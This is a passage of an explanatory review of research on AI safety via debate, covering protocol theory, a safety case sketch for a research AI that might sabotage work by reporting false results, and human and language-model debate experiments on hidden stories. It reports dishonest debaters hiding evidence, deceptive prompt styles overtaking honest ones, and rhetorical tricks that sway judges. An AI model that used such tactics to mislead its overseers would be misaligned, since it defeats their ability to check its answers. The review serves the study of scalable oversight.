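*How to Avoid Debate* (2026) instead studies protocols with a single prover and no opponent. Such protocols are harder to design for human judgment than for ordinary computation because, as Brown-Cohen and colleagues explain, the classic theorems showing that a weak checker can verify a powerful prover fail when part of the computation is a black box. Competition between two debaters is one way around this, they note.

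### How much of the judge's time

Human attention is likely to be the scarcest resource in a real debate. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) works out how little of a debate the judge has to read. It measures this in queries, each of which reads one bit (a 0 or 1) of the question or the debate.

Their method again has Alice write out a whole computation, this time as a network of simple logical operations. Bob names one operation that he says she got wrong. The judge reads that operation's location, its two inputs and Alice's result. For a computation with *m* operations, the judge therefore needs at most log₂ *m* + 3 queries, nearly all of them to read the location. For a trillion operations, that is about 43 queries.

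Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that every problem debate can efficiently decide can be handled with a number of queries proportional to the logarithm of the question's length. (These problems form the class PSPACE/poly, which is PSPACE with a limited amount of extra advice for each question length.) For a question a million bits long, they estimate about 20 queries. Any question of that length whose answer depends on every bit needs at least that many, and a long computation can need more, as the previous example shows.

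The result again assumes debaters with unlimited computing power. A query also reads only one bit, which is much simpler than a human judgment such as deciding whether a study has a clear flaw. Brown-Cohen and colleagues list debaters with limited computing power and tests with real language models as open problems.

### What an experiment can measure

Researchers can test some of these assumptions directly, but for others they can only look for signs of failure.

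| Assumption | What researchers can measure | What they can't establish |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The judge is right, apart from random noise | Disagreement between judges, and errors where there is an answer key | Shared errors on questions nobody can answer |
| Debaters can predict human judgment | How well their predictions match a sample of human ratings | Whether they match on the steps a liar would choose |
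| Arguments are stable | ρ, if there is an explicit rule for combining subclaims | An exact ρ for an argument in ordinary prose |
| The estimator is good enough | How well its probabilities match known answers | Whether some untried prover could exploit its errors |
| Debaters play optimally | Whether more training or a new opponent beats them | That no better argument exists |

Calibration is the easiest of these to test. A model is calibrated if the claims it calls 90% likely are true about 90% of the time. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* suggests sampling a model several times, or reading the probabilities it gives to "true" and "false", at each step of an argument. Kovařík and Carey's test, which swaps the speaking order, requires no answer key, but a debate can pass it and still reach the wrong answer.

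Optimal play is harder. Researchers could in theory tell from the prover's average reward whether training had worked, but only if the estimator responds well to whatever the prover does. A prover that often lies should then earn less than an honest one. Against a poor estimator, it may earn just as much, so the 2025 protocol's developers recommend training the estimator several times for every update to the prover.

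### A first attempt at training

Guan and Hou followed that advice in an experiment they presented at a 2026 symposium of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI). They ran three debates per question in each of up to 100 training rounds, updating the estimator every round and the prover every fifth round.

Two stronger models, GPT-5-mini and Gemini Flash 2.0, checked the claims several times and took a majority vote. The estimator learned from these verdicts on whether individual subclaims were true. This should have made its task easier than in the theory, where a human judges only at the end of a debate.

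Even so, the estimator's accuracy stayed at around 60%, and its probabilities showed no steady improvement. The prover's average reward was mostly negative. Guan and Hou compared the results with the assumptions behind the theorem:

| Assumption | What they looked at | What they found |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The estimator is well calibrated | Squared error of its probabilities | Large swings, no consistent improvement |
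| Splits are stable | Whether subclaims stayed relevant | Subclaims drifted away from the main claim |
| Each side adapts to the other | The prover's reward and how far it had changed | Almost no change, reward near or below zero |
| The final check is reliable | Agreement between repeated checks | Noisy rewards, only weakly related to correctness |

They describe the prover as exploiting weaknesses in the estimator. But they measured almost no difference between the trained prover and the model they started with, so a simpler explanation is that the prover hardly learned anything. In a sample debate from a larger, three-billion-parameter model, the subclaims had little to do with one another, and the estimator gave probabilities near 50% even though it had access to the whole story.

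Guan and Hou argue that the failure comes from a mismatch between the theory's incentives and the way models learn, not just from scale. Their experiment can't distinguish between these explanations because all the models were tiny by current standards. The main models had one billion parameters. The largest had eight billion and took four days to train for 120 rounds, and its results were no better. These models couldn't split a question sensibly, so the experiment doesn't show what would happen with a model that could.

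The stability result is also weaker than it looks, because the relevance of the subclaims doesn't show whether an argument is stable. An argument can stay on topic and still depend on every detail. To test the theorem's condition, the researchers would have needed to specify how the subclaims combined and measure how often small errors changed the conclusion. They also kept the debates short and included no questions with deliberately hidden flaws. They recommend training the estimator alone until its probabilities are reliable before letting the prover compete with it.

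### What a safety case would need

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* outlines one for an AI system that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage that research, for example by reporting false results. The company would use debate to train the system to be honest, and would keep training it while it was in use.

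The argument depends on four claims: that the system has become good at debate, that being good at debate makes it mostly honest, that it stays honest in use, and that occasional errors would not be disastrous. The theorems mainly concern the second claim, which they make more plausible if the questions have stable arguments and people reliably reward correct answers on the questions they judge.

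Most of the rest would have to come from experiments. For the first claim, researchers need evidence that training gets close to the equilibrium in the theorem. Guan and Hou's models did not get close to it. Researchers also need to know how often real research questions have stable arguments, and whether models can find them. A majority of studies is a convenient example because the rule for combining them is obvious, but most research conclusions have no such rule.

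Researchers need to test human judgment separately, because the theorems allow for random disagreement but not for mistakes that most people make in the same way. Testing the third claim requires following a trained system over time, on work that differs from its training questions. A system that is honest on average could still lie on the few occasions when lying does the most damage, so researchers would also have to show that no small set of errors could ruin the project.

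## Human debates about long stories: no gain in 2022, a gain in 2023

Researchers at New York University (NYU) and their collaborators ran three experiments in which people argued about short stories before human judges. In the two they published in 2022, written arguments did not make judges more accurate. In the 2023 experiment, judges did better with two opposing debaters than with a single expert who might be lying. These results do not necessarily conflict, because the experiments compared debate with different alternatives.

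### Stories that take half an hour to read

All three experiments used *QuALITY* (Pang, Parrish and colleagues, 2021), a reading test with 6,737 multiple-choice questions about texts of up to 6,000 words, most of them old science fiction stories. The question writers read each text in full and earned bonuses for hard questions. To find out which questions were hard, the researchers gave five people 40 seconds to search the text and another five seconds to answer. Other people read the whole text with no time limit. The hard half of the test consists of questions that most of the hurried readers got wrong. The majority vote of a new group of careful readers was right on 89.1% of those questions.

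The stories suit debate experiments because someone who has read one has a real advantage over someone who hasn't, and general knowledge helps little with invented characters. The evidence is also usually spread out. Careful readers said in 81% of their ratings of hard questions that answering took at least a long paragraph or two of context, so a debater can rarely settle a question with one short quotation.

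Samuel Bowman, who worked on all three experiments, describes another limit of the test in the talk *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*. Debaters quote from the story in every turn, so in a long enough debate they will have quoted all of it, and the judge can ignore the arguments and read the story.

### One argument for each answer

In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (2022), Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues reduced each question to the right answer and one tempting wrong answer. Fourteen freelance writers read the stories and wrote arguments of up to 500 characters, each supported by one to three quotations. Writers earned a bonus whenever a judge chose their answer, and the bonus was five times as large for a wrong answer because wrong answers are harder to defend.

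The judges were 194 online workers, who could look at the whole story but only for 90 seconds. Some had only the story, some also had the quotations, and some had the story, the quotations and the arguments. Clicking on a quotation took the judge to its place in the story. The table shows the judges' accuracy, split by which readers had found the wrong answer tempting when Pang and colleagues built the test.

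| What the judge had | Tempting to hurried readers | Tempting to careful readers | Tempting to both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Story | 70.2% | 62.5% | 68.0% |
| Story and quotations | 74.0% | 72.3% | 73.3% |
| Story, quotations and arguments | 71.2% | 67.7% | 71.7% |

The quotations helped with every kind of question. Adding the arguments made judges slightly less accurate, if it did anything.

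Many judges probably didn't read the arguments properly. Two full-length arguments would take most people over half a minute to read, but the typical judge spent 57 seconds on a question with arguments and 54 seconds on one without. In a follow-up survey of 91 judges, 21 said they mistrusted the arguments and chose to ignore them. This was sensible, because one argument in every pair was misleading, but it also meant that the honest argument couldn't help them.

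Giving judges more time would probably not have changed the result. In a pilot, raising the limit from 60 to 120 seconds made almost no difference to judges who had the arguments. Parrish and colleagues suspected that the arguments didn't help because the two writers had worked independently, so neither had pointed out what was wrong with the other's argument.

### Adding a reply

Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022), in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions*, tested that explanation. They hired ten writers to reply to the existing arguments. They hired 32 freelancers as judges and kept the 16 who did best in a trial. The judges had access to the story and up to five minutes for each judgment. They answered once after reading the original arguments and again after reading the replies, and could decline to answer. For comparison, the judges also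 answered questions with the story and quotations but no arguments.

One question was about the main concern of an alien ship carrying human passengers. The right answer was that it wanted to deliver them unharmed to its masters, and the wrong answer replaced the masters with bounty hunters. The writer defending the wrong answer said the masters were probably bounty hunters, since bounty hunters typically want their captives unharmed. The other writer replied that the story never mentions bounty hunters. No quotation can prove that, but a judge with the story on the screen can check by searching for the word "bounty".

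Judges were right 74.8% of the time without arguments and 72.2% of the time after reading the arguments and replies. The researchers then changed the bonuses so that it paid to answer only when a judge was at least 75% sure, up from 60%.

| Incentive | Material | Right | Wrong | No answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Answer if 60% sure | Without arguments | 74.8% | 17.5% | 7.7% |
| Answer if 60% sure | With arguments and replies | 72.2% | 20.7% | 7.1% |
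| Answer if 75% sure | Without arguments | 66.7% | 13.7% | 19.6% |
| Answer if 75% sure | With arguments and replies | 64.7% | 13.3% | 22.0% |

None of the differences between judging with and without arguments was statistically significant. Reading the replies changed judges' accuracy very little. Under the looser incentive, judges were right 72.8% of the time before reading them. With only 16 judges, the experiment could have missed a small benefit, but the results don't suggest a large one.

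Poor writing doesn't obviously explain why debate failed to help. The researchers rated a sample of the arguments and replies, and the averages were all above seven out of ten. Most replies also addressed the argument they were meant to answer. Parrish and colleagues suspected that some questions made debate especially difficult, such as those about a story's mood, where both answers can be partly right and the honest writer has no decisive fact to cite. They concluded that debate was not a helpful format for reading comprehension, but left open that it might help with highly technical tasks.

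### Hiding the story

Michael and colleagues did not give the judge the story. Between February and August 2023, 19 people served as both debaters and judges. Twelve were undergraduates on NYU's debate team, six belonged to the research team, and one was a master's student who had studied Jewish legal argument for six years.

A debate went like this:

1. The judge reads the question and two possible answers, and says how likely each is to be right.
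2. The debaters, who have the whole story, write their opening statements without seeing each other's.
3. The judge updates the probabilities, comments and asks questions. The debaters then reply one after the other.
4. The judge either asks for another round or ends the debate.

Each debater could write up to 750 characters per turn, of which up to 250 could be quotations. The software marked genuine quotations in yellow, so debaters could misinterpret the story but not pass off invented lines as quotations. The judge received both speeches at the same time, because dishonest debaters often took longer to write and the judge might have identified them by the delay.

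The judge's score was

log₂ *p* − 0.05*t*,

where *p* is the final probability the judge gave to the right answer and *t* is the number of extra rounds the judge asked for. Leaving the probabilities at 50% scores −1. Giving the right answer 90% scores about −0.15, and giving it 1% scores about −6.6, so a confident mistake is very costly. Another round costs little by comparison. A judge who is 90% sure should pay for one if they expect it to make them 92% sure.

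The researchers also chose their questions more strictly, using only those that every careful reader had answered correctly and that needed more than a sentence or two of context. In 91% of debates, the judge's opening probabilities were between 45% and 55%, so almost everything the judge knew about the answer came from the debaters.

### Why the consultant lies half the time

If a judge starts at 50% accuracy, almost any honest help would look like a success. To test whether the opponent mattered, Michael and colleagues compared debate with consultancy, in which a single expert defends a randomly assigned answer.

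The judge can question the expert for as long as they like. The consultant may write twice as much per turn as a debater and quote twice as many characters, so that the judge can receive as much material per round as in a debate.

In the talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*, Julian Michael calls consultancy a stand-in for RLHF. It is a worst case because it assumes the expert does everything possible to hide that an answer is wrong.

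Making the consultant wrong half the time also keeps the comparison fair. If the consultant were right 90% of the time, a judge could reach 90% accuracy by accepting every answer. One of the researchers behind these experiments gave this reason in a comment on *Open consultancy*, which argues for letting the consultant choose an answer. The researcher added that nobody would want to rely in practice on a consultant whose answer was assigned at random.

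### The spy and the invoice

Michael and colleagues published transcripts of one question they had run both ways, chosen because it showed the difference well. In the story *The Cool War*, a Russian spy called Pashkov sells weapons to two Cuban agents. The question is whether he wanted the agents as scapegoats for his own plans, which is the right answer, or to cause trouble for the Americans.

In the debate, the dishonest debater quoted Pashkov telling the Cubans, "We favor any disturbance close to the United States." After the opening statements, the judge gave the wrong answer a 70% probability. The honest debater then quoted a later scene, in which Pashkov takes an invoice he has stolen from the Cubans and leaves it in a stolen car. The Cubans are arrested soon afterwards. The judge ended the debate after three rounds, 99% sure of the right answer.

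In the consultancy, the consultant defended the wrong answer and relied on the same line about the United States. The judge was suspicious and asked what a dishonest person would use to support the other answer. The consultant mentioned the arrest but not the planted invoice. The consultant had earlier quoted the moment when Pashkov pockets the invoice, but the judge couldn't see why it mattered without knowing what Pashkov did with it. After eleven turns, the judge chose the wrong answer with 60% confidence and remarked that the consultant might be hiding evidence.

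The judge in the consultancy asked good questions but didn't know which scene to ask about, while an opponent who had read the story would have known.

### Ten points better than a consultant

The researchers also ran both formats with GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, in place of the human experts. The judges were always human.

| Format | Sessions | Judge accuracy | Average rounds | Characters quoted per round |
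| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Human debate | 154 | 84% | 2.7 | 362 |
| Human consultancy | 96 | 74% | 4.0 | 402 |
| GPT-4 debate | 87 | 78% | 3.8 | 127 |
| GPT-4 consultancy | 76 | 80% | 4.2 | 169 |

The ten-point gap between human debate and human consultancy is statistically significant, but only just (*p* = 0.04). The *p*-value stayed just below the usual 0.05 threshold when the researchers allowed for differences in skill between judges.

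Debates also had about a third fewer rounds than consultancies, but each round contained more text, so the experts wrote only about a tenth less in total. The difference in quoted evidence was larger: debaters quoted 3.5% of the story on average and consultants 5.8%. Michael and colleagues suggest that a judge can give some credit to a claim that the opponent has failed to refute, whereas a consultant has to support every claim with quotations.

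The judges were overconfident. When they were at least 95% confident after a human debate, they were right only 88% of the time. Their average score after debates was −0.89, barely better than the −1 they would have got by always answering 50–50. If they had stated 84% confidence in their chosen answer every time, they would have scored better than −0.8. In consultancies the average was −1.24, so a typical judge would have scored better by stopping at the start and answering 50–50. Bowman describes the debate result as both reassuring and worrying. The participants had practised for several hours a week over several months, yet judges still confidently chose the wrong answer on 6% or 7% of the questions. These errors matter most to an overseer, who would act on confident verdicts and set aside uncertain ones.

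### Where the errors came from

Michael and colleagues reviewed every session with human experts in which the judge chose the wrong answer. The percentages are based on 24 debates and 25 consultancies, and a wrong answer could have several causes.

| Cause of the error | Debates | Consultancies |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The honest side did not use important evidence | 46% | 20% |
| The judge missed a clear argument from the honest side | 38% | 20% |
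| The dishonest side played to a false intuition | 29% | 24% |
| The judge stopped after one round | 25% | 8% |
| The judge could not get key evidence from a dishonest consultant | – | 52% |

The researchers think the main cause of errors in debate should become rarer as debaters improve, because a better honest debater would find the missing evidence. They expect the main cause of errors in consultancy to get worse, because a consultant who is better at lying would hide more.

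The prediction about consultancy is the more convincing of the two, because in a debate the dishonest debater would improve as well. Researchers can find a quotation in the story that the honest debater should have used, but it is much harder to think of a lie that nobody tried and judge whether it would have worked. Michael and colleagues acknowledge this, and say that the high accuracy may be partly due to mistakes by the dishonest debaters. They saw no significant problem with obfuscated arguments, but their debaters could settle many disputes by quoting the story, which the physics debaters couldn't do.

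Some of the judges' own errors look easier to prevent. In a third of the debates they got wrong, they had stopped either after one round or immediately after changing their minds, before anyone could respond to their new reasoning. A rule requiring one more round would prevent both.

### GPT-4 was a poor liar

With GPT-4 as the expert, debate had no advantage over consultancy. The reason seems to be that GPT-4 was bad at defending wrong answers, so an opponent had little to expose. Human consultants arguing for the wrong answer fooled the judge 40% of the time, compared with 13% for GPT-4. Judges were less accurate when GPT-4 argued for the right answer (74%) than when it argued for the wrong one (87%). They learned to ask GPT-4 for a summary of the whole story, which could give the right answer away.

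GPT-4 was a weak debater in other ways too. It rarely engaged with its opponent's points, and 35% of the material it quoted was material it had already quoted, compared with 3% for people.

Michael and colleagues see a trend in these results. When skilled people replace GPT-4 as debaters and consultants, accuracy rises from 78% to 84% with debate and falls from 80% to 74% with consultancy. This pattern would be encouraging for using debate with more capable systems. But the comparison includes only two kinds of debater, and GPT-4's debates and consultancies did not differ significantly from the human ones. Michael and colleagues also point out that GPT-4 may have lied poorly because it was trained to be helpful and honest, not because it lacked skill. Testing the trend required many debaters of different strengths, and Khan and colleagues later ran such a test with language models.

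### Two different comparisons

| | One turn (2022) | Two turns (2022) | Open-ended debate (2023) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Judge's access to the story | All of it, for 90 seconds | All of it, for five minutes per judgment | Only what the debaters quote |
| Exchange | One argument per side | One argument and one reply per side | As many rounds as the judge wants, with questions |
| Debaters | 14 freelance writers | 10 freelance writers, replying to existing arguments | 19 people, mostly competitive debaters |
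| Judges | 194 online workers | 16 freelancers, selected in a trial | The same 19 people, over several months |
| Baseline | Story and quotations, no arguments | Story and quotations, no arguments | One expert, wrong half the time |
| Result | No gain | 72.2%, against 74.8% | 84%, against 74% |

The most important difference between the studies is the baseline. In 2022, the researchers tested whether arguments help a judge who already has the story and well-chosen quotations, whereas in 2023 they tested whether a judge who depends on experts does better with two of them than with one. The results don't contradict each other, because a second debater could protect a judge who relies on experts from being misled even if arguments add nothing for a judge who already has the text.

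The single-turn experiment showed that quotations alone help a judge, even one who can open the story. They probably help a judge who can't open it far more, but Michael and colleagues did not test a judge who saw the quotations without any arguments, so it is unclear how much of the 84% came from the debaters' reasoning and how much from the passages they chose. The 2022 result is a reason to take seriously the possibility that much of it came from the passages.

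Khan and colleagues tested human judges who could not see the story, with language models as the experts. Judges were right 60% of the time with no help, 78% with a consultant and 88% with a debate. A single expert therefore raised accuracy by 18 points, even though it defended the wrong answer half the time, and adding an opponent raised it by another 10. This supports the view that debate brought no gain in 2022 partly because the judges could see the story. But the judges with no help had no quotations either, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of the quotations from the effect of the arguments.

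Later experiments with human judges have mostly used the 2023 comparison between debate and consultancy. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) reports that people judged claims about COVID-19 more accurately after a debate than after a consultancy. Carro and colleagues still used Michael and colleagues' consultancy baseline in October 2026.

### Which explanations the data can separate

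A shortage of time probably doesn't explain the 2022 results. Judges in the two-turn experiment had more than three times as long as those in the single-turn experiment, and arguments still didn't help. Careless judging probably doesn't explain the results either, since keeping only the best half of the judges didn't produce a gain.

Having too few turns probably doesn't explain the lack of a gain in 2022 either. The human debates of 2023 lasted only 2.7 rounds on average, and adding replies in 2022 made no difference. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) also found that model judges were equally accurate after one turn and after two. Michael and colleagues argue that the possibility of another round matters more than the number of rounds. In their debates, anyone who lied might have to defend the lie for as long as the judge kept asking.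 The writers in 2022 knew exactly when the exchange would end, and those who wrote the replies were usually defending a position that someone else had first argued. This explanation is plausible, but no one varied the possibility of another round separately.

We cannot separate the remaining explanations, because the researchers changed several things at once. The 2023 judges couldn't see the story, could ask questions and had far more practice. Their debaters were more skilled, and their question set left out many of the ambiguous questions that had troubled the writers in 2022. Any of these changes could have made debate more useful. In a pilot, Michael and colleagues tried debates in which the judge couldn't ask questions, and found them more confusing for everyone, but they did not measure the effect on accuracy. To test the effect of seeing the story directly, researchers could give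 judges like those of 2023 five minutes with it and keep everything else the same.

The comparison between two advocates and one is much cleaner, since the same group of people took part under nearly the same rules. But the researchers developed the one-advocate condition, consultancy, only in June 2023, four months after the debates began. When the researchers started holding regular feedback sessions, participants were already experienced at judging debates but were still learning how to question a consultant. Adjusting for each judge's skill doesn't remove this difference in experience, so some of debate's ten-point advantage may have come from practice.

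## Language models debating hidden stories: prompted and best-of-N debaters

Khan and colleagues repeated the 2023 comparison of debate and consultancy, replacing the human debaters with language models. Researchers can adjust a model's debating skill, which they can't do with a person, so the experiment could test whether judges become more accurate as debaters get better at winning.

### Three rounds with a quotation checker

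As in 2023, the questions came from QuALITY's science fiction stories, and every careful reader had answered them correctly. Khan and colleagues paired each right answer with the wrong answer that careful readers considered the best decoy.

Two copies of a model read the story and defended opposite answers before a judge who couldn't see it. In each of three rounds, both wrote up to 150 words at the same time. Their instructions were to make their case in the first round, criticise the opponent in the second and answer criticism in the third. Consultants again got twice as many words per round.

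As in 2023, software marked the quotations that came from the story. The researchers instructed the judges to trust only these verified quotations, but at first the model judges ignored the marks. Accuracy stayed about the same when the researchers relabelled genuine quotations as unverified. They rewrote the instructions until relabelling the honest side's quotations lowered accuracy and relabelling the dishonest side's left it high.

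The main results used GPT-4-Turbo, then OpenAI's strongest model, as debater and consultant. The 21 human judges made 953 judgments on 47 questions.

| What the judge had | Model judge | Human judges |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The question alone | 48% | 60% |
| One consultant, wrong half the time | 54% | 78% |
| A debate | 76% | 88% |
| The whole story | about 92% | about 89% |

With a model judge, debate closed about 60% of the gap in accuracy between having no help and having the story. This gap is harder to measure for human judges. The 60% accuracy without help comes from a separate set of 24 questions, and the 89% accuracy with the story is the published score of careful readers on all of the test's hard questions. Those readers would probably score higher on the clearer questions used here. The comparison between debate and consultancy is more reliable, because the same judges answered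 the same questions in both formats. Letting human judges question the debaters between rounds made no difference to accuracy, so questioning is less likely to explain why debate helped in 2023 and not in 2022.

### Picking the best of N arguments

The researchers got these results without training the debaters, although Quanta Magazine described them as trained to be persuasive. The researchers instead used best-of-N sampling, in which a debater writes N versions of each speech and a second model, the preference model, picks one. The preference model was usually GPT-4-Turbo, with instructions like the judge's and no access to the story.

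1. The debater writes N versions, and the checker marks their quotations.
2. The program places each version in the transcript opposite a stock reply, in which the opponent merely asserts that its own answer is best.
3. The preference model names the better answer with a single letter, A or B. The program records the probability that the model gives to the debater's letter.
4. The version with the highest probability goes into the debate.

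Suppose a debater defending answer A writes four versions. The figures below are invented.

| Version | Probability of "A" | Score (natural logarithm) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Two long verified quotations, well explained | 97% | −0.03 |
| One verified quotation, little explanation | 88% | −0.13 |
| Repeats a quotation from the last round | 74% | −0.30 |
| Relies on a quotation that failed the check | 61% | −0.49 |

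Best-of-4 picks the highest-scoring of four versions. A debater that wrote only one version would score 80% on average. Real scores can be much closer together. In an example from the paper, two versions of a speech about a suspected swindler scored 99.98% and 95.4%, probably because the stock reply contains no evidence. The procedure never uses the correct answer, so it works the same way for a debater defending the wrong answer.

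In the other method, critique-and-refinement, a critic model that has read the story writes several criticisms of a draft. The preference model scores each one by the probability it gives to "yes" when asked whether the criticism is helpful, and the debater rewrites its speech using the highest-scoring one. This improved debaters less than best-of-N did. Best-of-16 was more persuasive than best-of-4 with eight critiques, although both take 16 calls to a model (four drafts, eight critiques and four rewrites for the latter). Khan and colleagues suggest that writing a useful criticism is harder than recognising a good argument.

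### Turning wins into a rating

To measure persuasiveness, the researchers held a tournament between 20 debaters, which they made by applying different amounts of selection to four models. Each debater played four opponents, mostly of similar strength, on 291 questions. It defended both answers to every question, so neither side gained an advantage from being assigned answers that were easier to defend.

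They converted the results into Elo ratings, the system used in chess. If two debaters have ratings *E*₁ and *E*₂, the first should win this share of their debates:

1 / (1 + 10^((*E*₂ − *E*₁)/400)).

A program finds the ratings that best fit the results of all the matches. Debaters with equal ratings are each expected to win 50% of the time. GPT-4-Turbo with best-of-16 was rated 141 points above Anthropic's Claude 2.1 without selection, which corresponds to winning 69% of the time. Like best-of-N, this rating method requires no answer key, so researchers could also use it on questions that nobody can answer.

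### Stronger debaters, more accurate judges

Khan and colleagues then had each debater argue against a copy of itself on 400 other questions. The higher a debater's rating, the more often the judge picked the right answer. They call the correlation strong but plot it without giving a slope. Accuracy also rose with debater rating when two weaker models served as judges. In consultancy, by contrast, judges became less accurate as consultants became more persuasive.

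Part of the decline in judge accuracy under consultancy comes from how often the judge believes the consultant. Michael said in *Empirical Progress on Debate* that the model judge did so about 90% of the time. Since half of all consultants defend a wrong answer, a judge who accepts 90% of answers can be right at most 60% of the time. If the consultant always wins, the judge is right half the time. Debate doesn't have this limit because the judge has to reject one of the two debaters. Michael's group later trained a better-calibrated judge, and accuracy still rose as debaters became stronger.

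The upward trend in debate also combines the effects of better models and selection. The choice of model affected a debater's rating more than selection did, and a better model may simply understand the story better. Selection alone also raised accuracy, but its effect on persuasiveness varied. GPT-3.5-Turbo with best-of-16 won 77% of debates against the same model without selection. GPT-4-Turbo with best-of-16 won only 53% against its own best-of-4 version and was about even with its best-of-32 version.

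The benefit was also smaller when the preference model and the judge favored different arguments. When GPT-4-Base, a version of GPT-4 without chat training, picked the arguments for a GPT-4-Turbo judge, accuracy was lower and rose less clearly with persuasiveness. Human judges were less accurate with two lower-rated debaters than with GPT-4-Turbo, consistent with the trend. But they were about equally accurate with those two debaters, even though the debaters' ratings were 139 points apart. The ratings came from model judges, and people evidently find different arguments persuasive than models do.

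### Why the right answer gained more

Debaters were more persuasive when they defended the right answer, and this advantage grew with their overall rating. This may be because models trained to be honest are bad at lying. They sometimes conceded when told to defend a wrong answer, which made the judge's job easy. Khan and colleagues tried to prevent this by choosing prompts that won more debates rather than ones that made judges more accurate.

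But honesty training doesn't easily explain why the advantage grew, because the same models also served as consultants, and selection helped consultants arguing for wrong answers more. Khan and colleagues suggest that consultants defending right answers were already doing well, while selection let the others discover deceptive approaches. In debates, too, the preference model's scores varied more between versions of a speech for the wrong answer, which should let selection improve those speeches more. Some effect of having an opponent seems to have outweighed this.

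Seeing evidence for both answers may have been enough to help the judges, even without rebuttals. Model judges did best after only one or two rounds, and in the first round neither debater had seen the other's speech.

### What the quotations contributed

Khan and colleagues also ran debates with only arguments, with only quotations, and with both. Judges were less accurate without quotations, because debaters defending wrong answers could lie more easily. They were much more accurate with quotations alone than with both. The arguments therefore helped the wrong side on balance, which fits the 2022 finding that quotations, but not arguments, helped human judges. The researchers kept the arguments because arguments make a debate easier for people to read and are closer to how people use language models.

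Quotations probably also explain some of the trend. Stronger debaters used more and longer verified quotations, while weaker debaters more often made quotations up. In 67% of the debates that human judges got wrong, the honest debater had chosen poor quotations. But the researchers removed quotations only from debates with their strongest debater, so the test can't show whether accuracy would still rise with persuasiveness if nobody could verify anything.

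This is a good reason to use verified evidence in debates, but it makes the 76% and 88% figures weaker evidence that lies are harder to defend than to refute. Elasky and colleagues suggest that some of the gains in hidden-story experiments come from finding evidence rather than better checking. Carro and colleagues tentatively propose that debate helps most when it gives the judge missing information, and less when the judge has to change an existing belief.

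### How far the result reaches

The questions suited debate because each had one clear answer, and a debater could usually find support for it in a text of about 8,000 tokens (word fragments). But in 26% of the debates that human judges got wrong, the right answer was hard to prove with quotations. In a scientific dispute, the relevant evidence might be spread over hundreds of papers, or a model might know something from its training that it can't cite. The judges also lacked information rather than ability, and in Khan and colleagues' earlier trials with nothing hidden, debate mostly failed to help.

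Best-of-N also puts only mild pressure on debaters, because it chooses among speeches that the model would have written anyway, while training can teach a model new ways to win. Kenton and colleagues noted in 2024 that debate's theoretical guarantees apply only to debaters that have finished training, so experiments like these are a proxy. They trained debaters in 2026. In one sample debate before a deliberately weakened judge, a debater used bold type and capitals for emphasis, and the judge was easily swayed.

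### Later tests with other debaters and stories

In *Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization*, Reedi, Gaven and colleagues (2025) partly replicated the trend on hidden QuALITY stories. They used the open Qwen 2.5 models and improved the debaters' instructions instead of selecting speeches. They began with 35 instructions in seven styles, such as logic, flattery and deception. After each tournament, they usually dropped the lower-rated half of the instructions in each style and had a model write new variants of the rest. They repeated this for 20 generations.

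Higher-rated instructions again led to more accurate judges, with a correlation of 0.89. But this figure comes from the smallest model and only ten questions. It also includes a style the researchers deliberately kept bad, with instructions such as "You use incoherent arguments". Including very poor debaters can make a correlation look stronger.

Logical instructions did best for most of a run with 100 questions, but deceptive ones overtook them in the last two generations. The starting instructions for deception included "You lie" and "You invent data", and the published prompts don't mention a check on quotations. Reedi and colleagues conclude that developers shouldn't optimise for persuasion alone. Their result suggests that the trend Khan and colleagues found may depend on verified evidence or stop after enough optimisation, but the result comes from one small model and can't distinguish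 between these explanations.

Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025), in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, found the same upward trend on school mathematics problems, where some debaters had a calculator and the judge didn't. They measured how much better an AI scores by arguing for the truth than for a falsehood, which avoids deciding how often a consultant lies. More capable debaters gained more from telling the truth, and consultants showed no significant trend. But the trend was also upward when the judge read a single argument with no opponent and no chance to ask questions. If that holds up, persuasiveness and truth can go together without an opponent. The experiment used only 100 questions and one small judge model.

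The most direct challenge comes from Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*. They showed 369 people debates about detective stories the participants had not read, and asked which of two suspects was guilty. In most debates, one side used a rhetorical trick: extra length, jargon, fallacies, or repeated use of information introduced early on. The tricks moved verdicts towards that side by 8.6 percentage points on average (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2), whether or not it was right. No single trick had a statistically significant effect.

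Judges were also right 63% of the time when the honest side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. This difference may come from the stories rather than the speaking order, because there were only four stories, and the honest side spoke first in two and second in the other two.

A more important limitation of the main result is that the opponent never had a chance to expose the trick. To isolate each trick, Liu and colleagues rewrote one side's speeches and left the other side's unchanged. The experiment therefore shows that people are vulnerable to such tricks, but it doesn't test whether debate can correct for them. Participants who correctly identified the side using a trick voted for it 48% of the time, while the others voted for it 63% of the time. Participants identified the side only after voting, so some may have been justifying their choice. Still, the gap suggests that an opponent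 able to point out the trick could have reduced its effect.

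## Debate when the judge sees everything but is weaker

When the judge sees everything, debate has to help it notice or understand something in the information it already has. In the story experiments, debate could also help by supplying a passage the judge hadn't seen. This test is harder, but it is closer to the situation of a supervisor who can open every file an AI system has written and still can't tell whether the program works.

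Khan and colleagues' few trials with nothing hidden used the same model as judge and debater, so the judge wasn't weaker either.

### Nine tests, four judges

Kenton and colleagues ran the first broad test with weaker judges in 2024. They turned nine existing benchmarks into questions with two answers and took 128 from each. Three benchmarks came with an article that only the debaters could read. Five had text questions with nothing hidden from the judge, on school mathematics, formal logic, difficult science, common misconceptions and general college subjects. The last had college-level questions about images that everyone could see.

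Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro played the debaters and consultants. They had three rounds, and each debate speech was the best of four drafts. Debate beat consultancy on every kind of task, but the comparison with a judge answering alone depended on both the task and the judge:

| Judge | Article hidden | Text, nothing hidden | Images, nothing hidden |
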